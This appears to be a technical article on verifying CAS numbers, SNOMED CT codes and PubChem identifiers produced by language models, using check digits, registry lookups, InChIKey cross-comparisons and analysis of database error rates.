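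2×1 + 0×2 + 0×3 + 0×4 + 0×5 + 3×6 = 20

Dividing 20 by 11 leaves 9, the check digit. A single wrong digit among the first six changes the sum by its position (at most 6) times the size of the error (at most 9). Since 11 is prime, it can't divide the product of two smaller positive whole numbers, so the remainder always changes. Swapping two different digits among the first six changes the sum by their distance apart times their difference. Both factors are less than 11, so the remainder changes here too. The rule also catches swaps of different digits that involve the check digit.

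However, the remainder can be 10, which doesn't fit in one digit. The scheme skips payloads that give this remainder, except for 181 numbers beginning with 4, which the Commission issued with a check digit of 1. A program that strictly applies the rule will reject these genuine numbers. ECHA's list numbers have the same layout as EC numbers but are not official EC numbers. New ones have started with a letter since December 2025, so a program that expects only digits will also wrongly reject them.

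CAS could also have divided by 11, since its payloads have at most nine digits, but it would have had to skip about one payload in eleven. SNOMED CT codes, which can have 18 digits, are too long for this method. A digit in position 11 would always add a multiple of 11 to the sum, so an error there would never change the remainder.

SNOMED CT instead uses a scheme that the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969. It replaces each digit with another according to its position, then combines the results using a ten-by-ten table. The table is based on the ten ways to rotate or flip a regular pentagon onto itself. Unlike in addition, the order of these moves generally affects the result. Together with the replacements, this lets the scheme detect every swap of unequal neighbouring digits and every error in a single digit.

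SNOMED's *Check-digit* lists three reasons for choosing Verhoeff's scheme: it detects more of the common typing errors than the alternatives, works on strings longer than ten digits and always produces an ordinary decimal digit. The page describes the check digit's purpose as catching errors in typing, transcription and communication, which all affect codes that started out correct.

| Scheme | Single wrong digits that pass | Swaps of unequal neighbours that pass | Random check digits that pass |
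|---|---|---|---|
| CAS number | 4% to 11% | None in the payload; about 1 in 9 with the check digit | 10% |
| EC number (strict rule) | None | None | About 9% |
| SNOMED CT code | None | None | 10% |
| PubChem CID, RxNorm identifier | All | All | No check digit |

The last column hardly varies because one decimal digit has only ten values. A better single-digit scheme catches more slips, but making a guess much less likely to pass requires more check digits or a larger set of characters. A UNII's final character can be a letter or a digit, so a random one would pass less than 3% of the time if all 36 characters were possible and equally likely.

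Without a check digit, even a small error in an identifier can't be detected from its digits alone. For example, changing a digit in acetaminophen's PubChem CID, 1983, gives another well-formed number.

A CAS check digit can also help detect codes from the wrong scheme. If a number has no hyphens, stdnum inserts them before checking it, so RxNorm's 198013 for a naproxen tablet becomes 198-01-3. The weighted sum of the other digits is 66, so the check digit should be 6 rather than 3, and the number fails. About one in ten such codes that are long enough would pass by chance.

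### Why so many invented SNOMED CT codes fail

A randomly chosen check digit should be wrong 90% of the time. Born and colleagues tested three models on hospital notes and found that, in most settings, more than 99% of the invented SNOMED CT codes had a wrong check digit.

It isn't clear which codes the 99% covers. Any code with a bad check digit is malformed, but malformed codes made up more than 99% of the distinct non-existent codes in only one of the nine results without retrieval. The 99% therefore probably covers only malformed codes, or counts a repeated code each time it appears. The lowest of the nine shares, 96%, is still above 90%, and the difference needs an explanation.

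One possibility is that many invented codes are real ones with a small slip. Verhoeff's scheme catches every single wrong digit, so these codes would fail 100% of the time instead of 90%. If nine in ten invented codes were single slips and the rest were random, the overall failure rate would be

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 90% = 99%.

A second possibility is that the model remembers no real codes and guesses at random. Suppose it makes 1,000 guesses, of which 900 fail the check and 100 pass. Any of the 100 that match existing codes are counted as real codes for the wrong concept, not as invented codes. If 80 match, 920 invented codes remain, and 900 of these (98%) have a bad check digit. For that share to reach 99%, about 91 of the 100 would have to match existing codes.

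That would require SNOMED CT to have used most of the numbers in the range where models' invented codes fall. This is conceivable because its entries are numbered roughly in order, though with gaps. Both explanations may be partly right. Comparing each invented code with the nearest real one would help distinguish the two explanations, since slips should usually be one digit away from the correct code.

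Both explanations suggest that the models seldom calculated the check digit for the codes they invented, because most of these codes would have passed if they had. This is unsurprising, since Verhoeff's tables are much harder to apply without software than a weighted sum, and the models could write only brief notes before answering.

The models were better at the two digits before the check digit, which mark the type of entry. SNOMED gives 100005 as the lowest possible code for a concept; its type is 00 and its check digit is 5. Only a few of the hundred possible pairs are valid types, so random pairs would usually fail. But invalid types were a significant problem in only two settings, both with GPT-5.2. They appeared in about 4% of its invented codes when it was given the phrases and in 27% when it had to find them. Some of these may have been LOINC codes, which GPT-5.2 sometimes gave by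 mistake. For example, the LOINC code 33728-7, read as a SNOMED CT code, has 28 where the type should be. The models had evidently learned the fixed pattern near the end of a SNOMED CT code, but not the check digit, which has to be calculated.

### What this implies for CAS numbers

The 99% figure is not a good estimate for CAS numbers. If a model's invented CAS numbers were random guesses, 90% would fail the check, and if they were real numbers with one wrong digit, 89% to 96% would fail, because the CAS rule misses some single-digit errors that Verhoeff's scheme catches. About 90% of a mixture of the two would fail. The share could be higher among numbers known to be fabricated. CAS also assigns numbers in sequence, so some guesses that pass will belong to real substances and won't be identified as fabricated.

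The check digit could also catch a much smaller share of fabricated numbers. The CAS rule is simple enough for a model to apply while reasoning, and a model that did so consistently would produce fabricated numbers that never fail the check. Nobody appears to have tested how often current models do this without being asked. A researcher could test it by asking a model for the CAS numbers of invented substances and counting how many answers have a correct check digit. A rate near 10% would suggest that the model is guessing, while a much higher rate would suggest that it is calculating the digit or copying real numbers. Searching the registry for the numbers could show which.

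A check-digit test catches a smaller share of all errors than of invented codes, because a real code passes even when it is the wrong one. When Born and colleagues supplied the phrases, only 20% to 32% of the wrong answers were non-existent codes, so a check-digit test could have removed at most that share. The share could be even smaller for CAS numbers, because they appear often in print and models therefore have more real numbers to memorise and attach to the wrong substance.

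## What it shows that an identifier exists

An existence lookup checks only whether a database contains an identifier. A lookup in the full CAS registry rejects both malformed numbers and well-formed ones that CAS has never used. It therefore adds more to a check-digit test when more well-formed numbers are unused.

Occupancy measures this:

occupancy = assigned identifiers ÷ well-formed identifiers in the same range

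If a registry has assigned 900 of the 1,000 well-formed numbers in a range, the range's occupancy is 90%, and a random well-formed guess in that range has a 90% chance of matching a real record.

### How full the CAS range is

Each CAS payload has exactly one correct check digit, so the payload of the latest number, read as a whole number, is roughly the number of well-formed CAS numbers up to that point. Dividing the size of the registry on the same date by that payload gives the occupancy.

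Announcements of milestones supply both figures. Cosmetics & Toiletries' *CAS Hits 40 Million* gives the number of the 40 millionth substance, registered in 2008, as 1073662-18-6. By then CAS had assigned more than 100 million numbers in all, because protein and DNA sequences get them too. The payload is about 107.4 million:

100 ÷ 107.4 ≈ 93%

In June 2015, CAS (2015) announced its 100 millionth substance, 1786400-23-4. That count leaves out sequences, and an archived page from CAS puts those at 65 million in late 2014:

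(100 + 65) ÷ 178.6 ≈ 92%

On average, CAS had used about 92 of the 100 possible numbers that share a first part.

These estimates could be off by several percentage points. Rounding the totals down makes the estimates slightly too low, but CAS may already have issued numbers above the milestone ones, which would make them too high. About 14 million numbers are unaccounted for in 2015. Some were probably deleted, if CAS counts only current substances, and CAS may have skipped others or reserved them for substances it had not yet published. A calculation that avoids the sequence count gives a similar result. Between the two milestones, the numbering advanced by 71.3 million and the count of non-sequence substances rose by 60 million, so those substances alone took up about 84% of the numbers in that range.

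CAS (2025) listed more than 294 million substances and 75.4 million sequences in March 2025. The larger figure probably includes the sequences already, so adding the two would count them twice. Sciencebase's *100 million chemicals* reported 219 million substances that same month, which is almost exactly 294 million minus 75.4 million.

The registry has since passed 300 million. If occupancy is still 92%, the numbering has reached about 300 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 326 million, so the newest numbers start with roughly 3260000. If occupancy has fallen to 85%, they start with about 3530000. Either way, a number with a seven-digit first part beginning with 4 or higher is almost certainly unassigned. The numbering had already passed every number with a shorter first part by 2008.

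### PubChem and SNOMED CT

A PubChem CID has no check digit, so every positive whole number is well formed. The *PubChem CID-SMILES topology classification snapshot* (2026) contains 123,853,571 CIDs. An archive of PubChem's three-dimensional structures has 6,814 files, each covering a block of 25,000 CIDs, which means that the numbering extends to at least 170.35 million:

123.9 ÷ 170.35 ≈ 73%

The true figure may be lower, because the archive may have no file for some blocks. The archive is undated, so the two counts may come from different times. The numbering already had gaps in 2006, when Depth-First's *Hacking PubChem* found that some of PubChem's download files, each covering 10,000 consecutive CIDs, contained fewer than 10,000 compounds.

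SNOMED CT uses a much smaller share of its possible codes. An 18-digit code has 15 digits for the concept's own number, which allows about a quadrillion possibilities. SNOMED CT has several hundred thousand concepts, so fewer than one in a billion of those numbers are in use.

Models tend to write codes of familiar lengths rather than guess across that whole range, and a larger share of the possible codes at those lengths is assigned. A nine-digit code has six digits for the concept's own number, which allows 900,000 concepts. If 350,000 concepts had codes of this length, about 39% of the possible numbers would be assigned. A lookup still catches most invented codes, mainly because models usually get the check digit wrong.

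| Invented identifier | Chance that it exists |
|---|---|
| CAS number in the issued range, correct check digit | About 92% |
| CAS number in the issued range, random check digit | About 9% |
| PubChem CID up to 170 million | At most about 73% |
| Nine-digit SNOMED CT code, correct type and check digit | Up to about 40% |
| Nine-digit SNOMED CT code, correct type, random check digit | Up to about 4% |
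| 18-digit SNOMED CT code | Close to zero |

### When an invented number belongs to something

If a model invents 1,000 CAS numbers in the issued range with random check digits, about 900 fail a check-digit test. Of the 100 that pass, about 92 belong to real substances, so looking them up exposes only about 8 more fabrications. If the model calculates the check digits correctly, all 1,000 pass the test and about 920 belong to real substances.

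An invented CAS number that passes the check-digit test therefore usually belongs to some other substance, which makes it mismatched, not fabricated. That substance is likely to be obscure and may not be an ordinary chemical, since about a quarter of the registry's entries are sequences. Anyone who opened the record would probably notice the mismatch, but a program that tests only whether the record exists would accept the number.

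Occupancy also affects what researchers can infer from a wrong answer. In the SNOMED CT tests by Born and colleagues, at least two-thirds of the wrong codes were real. Random guesses with bad check digits would rarely produce real codes, so the models had probably learned most of these codes and attached them to the wrong phrases. The same result for CAS numbers would be harder to interpret, because a model that guessed every payload and calculated the check digits would also produce mostly real numbers.

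### What a missing record means

Users without a subscription to the full registry can search CAS Common Chemistry instead, but it contains only about one in 600 of the registry's substances (nearly 500,000). A correct number for a rare research compound will almost certainly be missing from it.

Jacobs and colleagues describe Common Chemistry as covering chemicals of concern, ingredients of consumer products, commonly regulated chemicals and chemicals that often appear in undergraduate courses, so a missing record is informative when the user asked about a common chemical. If a model gives a number for toluene and Common Chemistry has no record of that number, it is almost certainly wrong for toluene, even if it belongs to another substance.

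Two hypothetical batches of 1,000 numbers show the difference:

| | Common industrial chemicals | Rare research compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct numbers | 900 | 500 |
| Invented numbers | 100 | 500 |
| Correct numbers found in Common Chemistry | 855 | 5 |
| Invented numbers found | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers not found | 145 | 995 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 69% | 50% |

A missing record raises the chance that a number is wrong from 10% to 69% for the industrial chemicals. For the research compounds, the chance stays at about 50%, so the user learns almost nothing from the lookup.

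For common chemicals, the smaller Common Chemistry database is a better filter than the full registry. A random well-formed number in the issued range has about a 92% chance of being in the registry but only about a 0.15% chance of being in Common Chemistry (500,000 ÷ 326 million). The chance of being in Common Chemistry is probably higher for short numbers, because many familiar chemicals entered the registry early.

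Other open databases cover different substances. *ChEBI*, a paper by the ChEBI database's curators, reports 201,471 entries, 61,961 of them fully curated. PubChem is much larger, but many of its compounds have no published CAS number. Baskaran and colleagues found 6-OH BDE-68, which is related to a group of flame retardants, only in PubChem. If a model gives a CAS number for such a compound, no open database can confirm it.

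A successful lookup in an open database can also mislead. Many of the CAS numbers on public websites didn't come directly from CAS, and Jacobs and colleagues warn of significant quality problems among them. A search may find an invented number because a supplier once made the same mistake. PubChem links the numbers it has taken from Common Chemistry to the matching CAS page, so a user can tell which ones come from CAS.

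### Deleted and replaced records

The full registry keeps a record of deleted numbers. Stanford University Libraries' *Searching with a Registry Number*, a guide with examples from 1993, shows how STN, CAS's subscription search system, handles them. CAS had deleted 83541-34-8 and replaced it with 66584-72-3, the number for ansamitocin P 3. If a user searches for the deleted number, STN takes them straight to the current record. If they ask to display the deleted number, STN shows a nearly empty record that gives the replacement.

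The guide also gives the example of 93541-34-8, which differs from the deleted number only in its first digit. STN rejects it as invalid. A check-digit test would also reject it, because the last digit should be 5.

Some substances have two current numbers because chemists can draw their structures in two ways. CAS treats one as preferred and the other as alternate, and the guide gives fluorescein dyes as an example. A search for the alternate number leads to the preferred record. If a program looks up one number and gets back another, the original isn't necessarily wrong or outdated. CAS's 2025 description of the database still includes fields for deleted, replacing, preferred and alternate numbers.

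*CAS Common Chemistry API in R*, by Nguyen and Moen, shows the record that Common Chemistry returns to a program. The "rn" field contains the current number, and "replacedRns" contains any superseded ones. For ethyl cyclohexanepropionate (10094-36-7), "replacedRns" is empty. A checking program should compare "rn" with the number it submitted. If the submitted number appears only in "replacedRns", it is outdated, and the program can offer the current one.

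A PubChem CID that is missing from a current download may be outdated rather than fabricated. It may have been correct when someone printed it, then dropped out of the collection because suppliers withdrew the submissions behind it or PubChem changed how it standardizes the structure.

SNOMED CT keeps retired concepts in its releases and marks them as inactive, so a program has to check a code's status as well as whether it exists. A code missing from a release may belong to another country's extension, like the UK codes that Claude Opus 4.6 gave for hospital notes.

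| Source | No record found | Record found, but not current |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAS registry | CAS has not published a substance under that number | Deleted number, with its replacement |
| CAS Common Chemistry | Unassigned, or outside the selection | Superseded number, listed with the current one |
| PubChem, current CID list | Never assigned, or no longer current | Not applicable |
| SNOMED CT release | Never assigned, or part of another extension | Inactive concept |

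### What CAS allows in bulk checks

A few numbers are easy to check by hand, but checking thousands with a program raises licensing questions. CAS's *Information Use Policy* (2024) lets a user keep at most 5,000 records at a time. It prohibits scripts that download records in batches or automate a manual process, as well as entering CAS information into a language model, public or private. A subscriber needs a licence or written permission that overrides these rules to check a model's numbers against the full registry automatically, or to give the records back to the model so that it can correct itself.

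Common Chemistry is more permissive for non-commercial users. Its Creative Commons licence lets them copy, share and adapt the data if they credit CAS. They can also query it by program, but this now requires a key. CAS issues keys through a request form that lists machine learning as a supported use. Nguyen and Moen's example program checks a list of numbers and pauses for a second after each one. At that speed, 10,000 numbers take nearly three hours.

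Companies have to pay to use the Common Chemistry interface commercially. The terms set by CAS (2022) limit this use to a company's private, internal purposes and require the company to erase all copies when the licence ends. They also incorporate the general policy, including its restrictions on language models, unless the company's order specifies otherwise. CAS says that an organisation needs a separate licence to publish CAS numbers or use them in a product it offers to the public.

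A user without a subscription can order a search of the full registry for a single rare compound. CAS promises a result within 24 hours on working days and includes a copy of the record if the name or number matches one.

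## Comparing the name, the number and the structure

An existence lookup finds a record for 58-58-2 whether the user asked about caffeine or puromycin. To check that the number belongs to the intended substance, a program also has to look up the name. A cross-lookup resolves the name and the identifier separately and compares the resulting structures. This can detect mismatches that pass both a check-digit test and an existence lookup.

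### The procedure

A cross-lookup has five steps:

1. Find the structure for the name. The name should come from the user's question or the label on the bottle, not from the model's answer.
2. Find the structure for the identifier without using the name.
3. Calculate an InChIKey for each structure with the same software and compare the full keys.
4. If the keys differ, compare only the first blocks, which leave out stereochemistry and isotopes.
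5. If the first blocks differ too, remove water and salt components, such as hydrochloric acid, from both structures. Then recalculate the keys and compare them again.

The two lookups have to be separate. The ZINC entry for metformin hydrochloride contains the CAS numbers of both the salt and the base. A program that finds this entry by name and only checks that it contains the model's number will accept either number.

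A program can find the structure for a name by searching databases or, if the name is systematic, by applying naming rules. The free program OPSIN applies the rules. Müller (2025), in *How to crack a SMILES*, cites a precision of more than 99.8% for it, but it can't interpret trade names. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) describes a system that first checks the names of reagents and solvents against a list of common abbreviations, then searches PubChem and finally runs OPSIN. If all three fail, a language model proposes a structure, which the system accepts if RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, can read it. But RDKit can also read a well-formed structure of the wrong molecule, so such a proposal shouldn't count as an independent source in a cross-lookup.

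The comparison can have six outcomes:

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full keys match | Same structure | Accept the identifier, if the structure fully defines the substance |
| Only the first blocks match | A stereoisomer, an isotope-labelled form, or a record with missing details | Find out which form the user means |
| Keys match only after removing salts or water | A salt, a hydrate or the free base | Name both substances and ask which one the user means |
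| Nothing matches | A different substance | Reject the identifier |
| The name leads to several structures | An ambiguous name | Ask for a more specific name |
| A lookup finds no structure | Unknown | Mark the identifier as unverified |

### Three worked cases

| Name or number | Substance found | InChIKey |
|---|---|---|
| "caffeine" | Caffeine | RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| 58-58-2 | Puromycin dihydrochloride | MKSVFGKWZLUTTO-FZFAUISWSA-N |
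| "metformin" | Metformin | XZWYZXLIPXDOLR-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| 1115-70-4 | Metformin hydrochloride | OETHQSJEHLVLGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| "copper(II) sulfate pentahydrate" | The pentahydrate | JZCCFEFSEZPSOG-UHFFFAOYSA-L |
| 7758-98-7 | Anhydrous copper(II) sulfate | ARUVKPQLZAKDPS-UHFFFAOYSA-L |

**Caffeine with 58-58-2.** The number 58-58-2 belongs to puromycin dihydrochloride. Caffeine's key comes from the *Caffeine* entry in the NORMAN Suspect List Exchange, a collection of chemical lists for environmental research. Puromycin dihydrochloride's key comes from NCATS, a research centre of the US National Institutes of Health. The keys differ in every block except the last. Removing the two units of hydrochloric acid from the salt leaves puromycin (C₂₂H₂₉N₇O₅), a different compound from caffeine (C₈H₁₀N₄O₂). The program should reject the number, even though it passes the check-digit test and belongs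 to a real substance.

**Metformin with 1115-70-4.** The key for the base, from CAS Common Chemistry, and the key for the hydrochloride, from DrugBank, differ in all 14 characters of the first block. The InChIs behind the keys still show the relationship. The base's InChI contains the formula C4H11N5. The salt's, which also appears in the NCATS record, contains C4H11N5.ClH, where ClH is the hydrochloric acid. Once the program removes the ClH, the two InChIs are identical, so it should report that the number belongs to a salt of the named substance.

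The matching second blocks of the two keys aren't evidence that the compounds are related. Caffeine and both copper sulfates have the same second block, UHFFFAOYSA, because none of these structures includes stereochemistry or isotope labels.

The result also depends on the name the user gives. The FDA record for metformin hydrochloride lists brand names such as Fortamet and Glumetza. If a user asks about Fortamet and the model answers 1115-70-4, the full keys match.

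**Copper(II) sulfate pentahydrate with 7758-98-7.** The Compendium of Pesticide Common Names gives this number and key for the anhydrous salt, and ChEBI has the same key. The NCATS record for the pentahydrate includes five separate water molecules. The structures match once the program removes the water, so the number belongs to a different hydration state of the same salt.

The program should remove water before salts and stop as soon as the keys match. Copper and sulfate are both common salt components, so a program that removed all such components from copper sulfate would have nothing left to compare. The program should also record what it removed, because copper sulfate's monohydrate and pentahydrate are identical without their water.

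The result is less clear if the user asks for "cupric sulfate". CISMeF's *Cupric Sulfate*, an entry in a medical catalogue from Rouen University Hospital, uses that name for the pentahydrate, while the Compendium uses it for the anhydrous salt. A program that consults only the Compendium would accept 7758-98-7, and one that consults only CISMeF would report a mismatch. CymitQuimica's *Copper sulfate*, a supplier's page for the anhydrous number, also lists "Copper(2+) Sulfate Hydrate (1:1:5)" as a synonym, although that name describes the pentahydrate.

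### How strict should the comparison be?

Comparing full InChIKeys can flag differences that don't matter. CymitQuimica gives the key of anhydrous copper sulfate as UGWKCNDTYUOTQZ-UHFFFAOYSA-N, which doesn't match ChEBI's key. The substance is the same, but the supplier's structure has uncharged copper and sulfuric acid where ChEBI's has copper and sulfate ions. Comparing only the first blocks doesn't help here, because copper's charge affects the first block. The last character of the key covers only added or missing protons. A program has to convert both structures to the same drawing style before calculating the keys.

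The uncharged style is common because CAS uses it. Glüge, McNeill and Scheringer (2023), in *Getting the SMILES right*, found that SciFinder, CAS's paid search service, shows salts without charges and with an extra hydrogen. Its SMILES strings also omit the number of copies of each component, so a disodium salt appears with one sodium. Similarly, CymitQuimica's page for copper sulfate pentahydrate gives an InChI with five water molecules but a SMILES string with only one, so a program that started from the SMILES string would check the monohydrate.

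Keys printed on web pages can also cause false alarms. Fisher Scientific's *CAS RN 58-58-2* gives MKSVFGKWZLUTTO-MLYJQVMKNA-N for puromycin dihydrochloride. The second block of this key differs from the one in the NCATS record, which normally indicates a different stereoisomer, but the SMILES strings on the two pages describe the same stereochemistry. The blocks differ because Fisher's key was calculated with non-standard settings, as shown by the second-to-last letter of its second block, which is N instead of the standard S. Step 3 therefore recalculates both keys.

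A looser comparison avoids many of these alarms but misses real errors. The first block of the InChIKey is the same for epinephrine and its mirror image, and for ordinary metformin and the version with deuterium. If a program removes salts before comparing and reports only "match", it will accept the hydrochloride's number for metformin itself, which can make a weighed dose wrong.

The right level of matching depends on the purpose. Someone ordering or weighing a chemical needs the full keys to match, while someone searching for studies of a drug's effects may want the salt and the base together. A program can serve both by reporting the closest level at which the structures match instead of "pass" or "fail".

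Some recent projects match records strictly. *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026) treats the PubChem CIDs in its source data as provisional and checks them against full InChIKeys and other structural representations. A match that ignores stereochemistry can't override a conflict in stereochemistry. For one source, TCMKD, the researchers accepted 34,670 records under strict rules and another 1,669 using names, CAS numbers and formulas as further evidence. They kept ambiguous and conflicting records for reference but excluded them from the final list.

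### Letting databases vote

Müller's program, MoleculeResolver, looks up a name or CAS number in up to nine services and compares the structures they return. The services include PubChem, CAS Common Chemistry, ChEBI and the EPA's CompTox Chemicals Dashboard. The program first redraws all the structures in one style and then chooses between them as follows:

1. It looks for structures that a set minimum number of services returned and picks the most frequent.
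2. If there is no clear winner, it ignores stereochemistry. If the candidates then match, it picks the one with the most detail.
3. If that fails and the search used a name, it picks OPSIN's structure.
4. Otherwise, it runs the names in the retrieved records through OPSIN and picks a candidate whose names lead back to the same structure.
5. If several candidates remain, it picks the one whose SMILES string comes first alphabetically. It gives a warning only if the user has turned that option on.

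The last rule ensures that the same search always gives the same result. Its choice is arbitrary, so a program that checks a model's answers should report such a case as ambiguous. Rule 2 can also cause mistakes with racemates. If some services return epinephrine without stereochemistry and others return the L form, the program may choose the L form even though the number belongs to the racemate.

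Müller tested how the number of services required to agree affected the results. When more services had to agree, a larger share of the returned structures was correct (higher precision), but the program found correct structures for fewer substances (lower recall). For names, recall fell roughly linearly as the requirement rose. It fell less for CAS numbers, which showed good agreement across up to three databases.

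Müller also compared results with and without stereochemistry. When one service was enough, precision was about 5% to 6% lower if the stereochemistry had to match. The gap narrowed as more services had to agree.

CAS numbers gave better results than names overall, so Müller recommends searching by number when the number is trustworthy. A number that a language model has written from memory isn't. The name usually comes from the user, so it is the better starting point, and the number needs checking. Müller also suggests searching for both and comparing the structures, without assuming that either identifier is right, which suits this situation better.

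MoleculeResolver also has an optional function that repairs CAS numbers by replacing digits with their neighbours on a keyboard until the check digit is valid. This makes sense for typing errors but not for a language model's errors, which don't come from a keyboard. Even a typing error can be repaired wrongly. Replacing digits in 68-23-4 with their neighbours can give the number of either norethynodrel or norethisterone, so the function could return the wrong hormone. Comparing molecular formulas wouldn't reveal the mistake because the two hormones have the same formula. Their InChIKeys differ, so a cross-lookup with the original name would catch it.

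### Errors in the reference data

A cross-lookup can also fail because the database is wrong. Glüge and colleagues looked for such errors among 8,590 organic substances registered under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. These are industrial chemicals that companies make in or import into Europe at more than one tonne a year. The researchers took the CAS numbers, where available, from ECHA's database and looked up the corresponding structures in PubChem and CompTox. They converted the structures to InChIs, inspected the mismatches by hand and used SciFinder to find the correct structure for each number.

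| Database | Entries with a structure | Inconsistent entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHA | 8,109 | 346 | 4.3% |
| CompTox | 6,564 | 197 | 3.0% |
| PubChem | 6,989 | 193 | 2.8% |

These add up to 736 inconsistent entries, or 3.4% of the entries with a structure. The number of substances affected may be smaller, because the same substance can have an inconsistent entry in more than one database. For another 48 entries, the databases conflicted and checking SciFinder didn't resolve the conflict.

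Most of PubChem's inconsistencies were missing stereochemistry, which a comparison of first blocks would ignore. In the ECHA and CompTox databases, most involved the structure itself. Glüge and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one such error, an oxygen atom in place of a sulfur atom, put the predicted balance between the chemical's solubility in octanol and in water off by 75%.

An inconsistent entry doesn't show whether the number or the structure is wrong. For ECHA's 346 entries, the researchers used the chemical name as a third piece of evidence:

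- In 39%, the name agreed with the CAS number.
- In 16%, it agreed with the structure.
- In 14%, it agreed with neither.
- In 31%, software couldn't convert the name into a structure, mostly because the name contained errors.

The number was more likely to be right than the structure, but not by enough to accept it without checking. Only the company that registered the substance knows whether it meant the number or the structure.

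Corrections have been slow. When the researchers rechecked the flagged ECHA entries in June 2022, the inconsistent structure had disappeared from 28 and changed in six others. ECHA generally can't correct an entry until the company updates its registration. The databases have changed since then, so current error rates may differ. Müller used a corrected version of the researchers' list as one of MoleculeResolver's four test sets.

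A 3% error rate in the database matters most when the model is usually right. Suppose a program checks 1,000 CAS numbers, and the database gives the wrong structure for 3% of the correct ones. If the model gets 700 numbers right, the program wrongly flags about 21 of them and correctly flags up to 300 errors. If the model gets 990 right, the program wrongly flags about 30 and correctly flags at most 10. At least three-quarters of the flags are then false, and a user who replaces every flagged number could make the list worse.

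### When names lead to different structures

Names cause more trouble than numbers. *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues, 2015) examined eight databases for identifiers that matched more than one structure. The identifiers included brand names, generic names, research codes and CAS numbers, but not systematic names.

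Within a single database, between 0.1% and 15.2% of the identifiers were ambiguous, with a median of 2.5%. When two databases shared an identifier, the structures differed much more often, in 17.7% to 60.2% of cases, with a median of 40.3%. Careful curation didn't prevent these mismatches. Only 0.1% of DrugBank's identifiers were ambiguous within DrugBank, but 45.2% of those it shared with a manually checked part of ChemSpider had different structures in the two databases.

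Many of these disagreements were about details such as stereochemistry or the presence of salts. Ignoring stereochemistry reduced the ambiguity between databases by a median of 13.7 percentage points, and removing small components such as salts reduced it by 4.9 points. But the median ambiguity was still 25.4% when stereochemistry was ignored. Some of the names describe whole classes of chemicals. "Triglyceride", for example, matched about 14,000 compounds in the Human Metabolome Database.

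These percentages show why a program shouldn't stop at the first structure it finds for a name. The researchers downloaded their data in February 2013, so the percentages don't measure the databases' current quality.

Links between databases have similar problems. *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Kors and Muresan, 2012) compared the structures in records that databases had linked to each other. Agreement ranged from 25.8% to 93.7%, or from 47.6% to 95.6% when stereochemistry was ignored. The lowest figures were for a database that often linked one compound to several PubChem records. For its compounds with a single link, agreement was 79.3%. A program that follows an existing link instead of searching for the name and the number separately will repeat any error in that link.

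### Why agreement can mislead

If three databases give the same structure for a CAS number, the structure is probably right, but databases often copy from one another. Suppose each of three databases is wrong about 3% of substances. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about a particular substance is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0027%,

or about one in 37,000. If all three copied their data from the same source, the chance is 3%, or about one in 33. Even if only a tenth of the errors spread to all three databases, the chance is about 0.3%, more than a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

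The databases that a cross-lookup would use often copy from one another. Müller notes that CAS Common Chemistry, CompTox and PubChem exchange names and CAS numbers, and finds that their results are strongly correlated, especially for searches by CAS number. MoleculeResolver still counts these databases as separate votes. Akhondi and colleagues (2015) warn that voting can favour an error that one database has copied from another. Glüge and colleagues point out that their method fails if every database contains the same wrong entry.

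Copying also affects tests of these tools. Müller built the largest of the four test sets, with 35,305 entries, from CAS Common Chemistry. MoleculeResolver also searches that service and counts its answer as a vote, so on this set the tool was tested against one of its own sources. The set based on the work of Glüge and colleagues is a fairer test because researchers had corrected it by hand.

The language model may also have learned its mistake from one of these databases. Checking the answer against the same page, or a copy of it, would then make the mistake look correct. Independent sources provide better evidence, such as CAS's own record for the number and the structure OPSIN generates from a systematic name.

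### What a cross-lookup misses

A cross-lookup can't detect an error if the name and the number agree but both denote the wrong substance. If a user asks which salt of a drug is in a particular tablet, for example, the model might name the wrong salt and give that salt's correct CAS number, and the lookup would find no mismatch. The same happens when a user with a bottle of metformin hydrochloride types only "metformin", because the name and the number then both refer to the free base.

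Some substances with different CAS numbers also have identical structure records. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, and databases often represent each as a single carbon atom, which gives them the same InChIKey. A cross-lookup could therefore accept diamond's number, 7782-40-3, for graphite. Similarly, a database may record a racemate without stereochemistry, which makes its structure identical to that of the same compound with unreported stereochemistry.

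Many commercial materials, including plant extracts, petroleum products and most polymers, have no single structure to compare. Glüge and colleagues checked only 8,590 substances, 37% of those registered under REACH, partly because they had to leave out such materials. They also found polymers in ECHA's database with the structure of the monomer, the small molecule that forms the polymer's repeating unit. A cross-lookup could therefore wrongly match the monomer's number to the polymer.

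Some single compounds are also impossible to check. ECHA's public database had only a name for 44 of the 8,590 substances, with no CAS number or structure, and the name could be as uninformative as "CS 372". New research compounds may be missing from open databases. In these cases the result is "unverified", however confident the model's answer sounds.

Drug codes need a different comparison because many products contain the same ingredient. A 500 mg tablet and an 850 mg tablet of metformin hydrochloride have different National Drug Codes but the same InChIKey. To check a National Drug Code, a program has to compare the ingredient, strength, dosage form, company and package in the code's record with what the user asked for. For an RxNorm code, it compares only the ingredient, strength and form.

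### Automatic checks on a model's chemistry

Nobody appears to have measured how many wrong CAS numbers from language models a cross-lookup catches. The closest experiment is by Polat and colleagues, whose software extracts claims about formulas and materials from a model's answer and checks them against databases such as PubChem. If a claim fails, the software gives the model the correct value and has it answer again.

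The researchers tested four models on 528 prompts. For molecular formulas, the software caught 82% of the errors, and the models corrected 97% of those. With an initial error rate of 22%, the expected rate after correction is

22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) ≈ 4.5%,

which is close to the 4% that the researchers observed. For formation energies, the software caught only 19% of the errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

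In a separate test on the models' original answers, the software flagged 92% of the wrong formulas, but only 51% of its flags were correct. A language model judging the answers without a database flagged fewer of the wrong formulas (71%), but 86% of its flags were correct. Unlike the software, it could not supply a reference value as a correction.

False alarms can turn right answers into wrong ones. In a test on physical constants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got everything right at first, but their scores fell to 94% and 97% after the checks. These drops could be due to chance. One constant in the reference data had followed an outdated convention, and in a repeat test with corrected values, neither model lost any correct answers.

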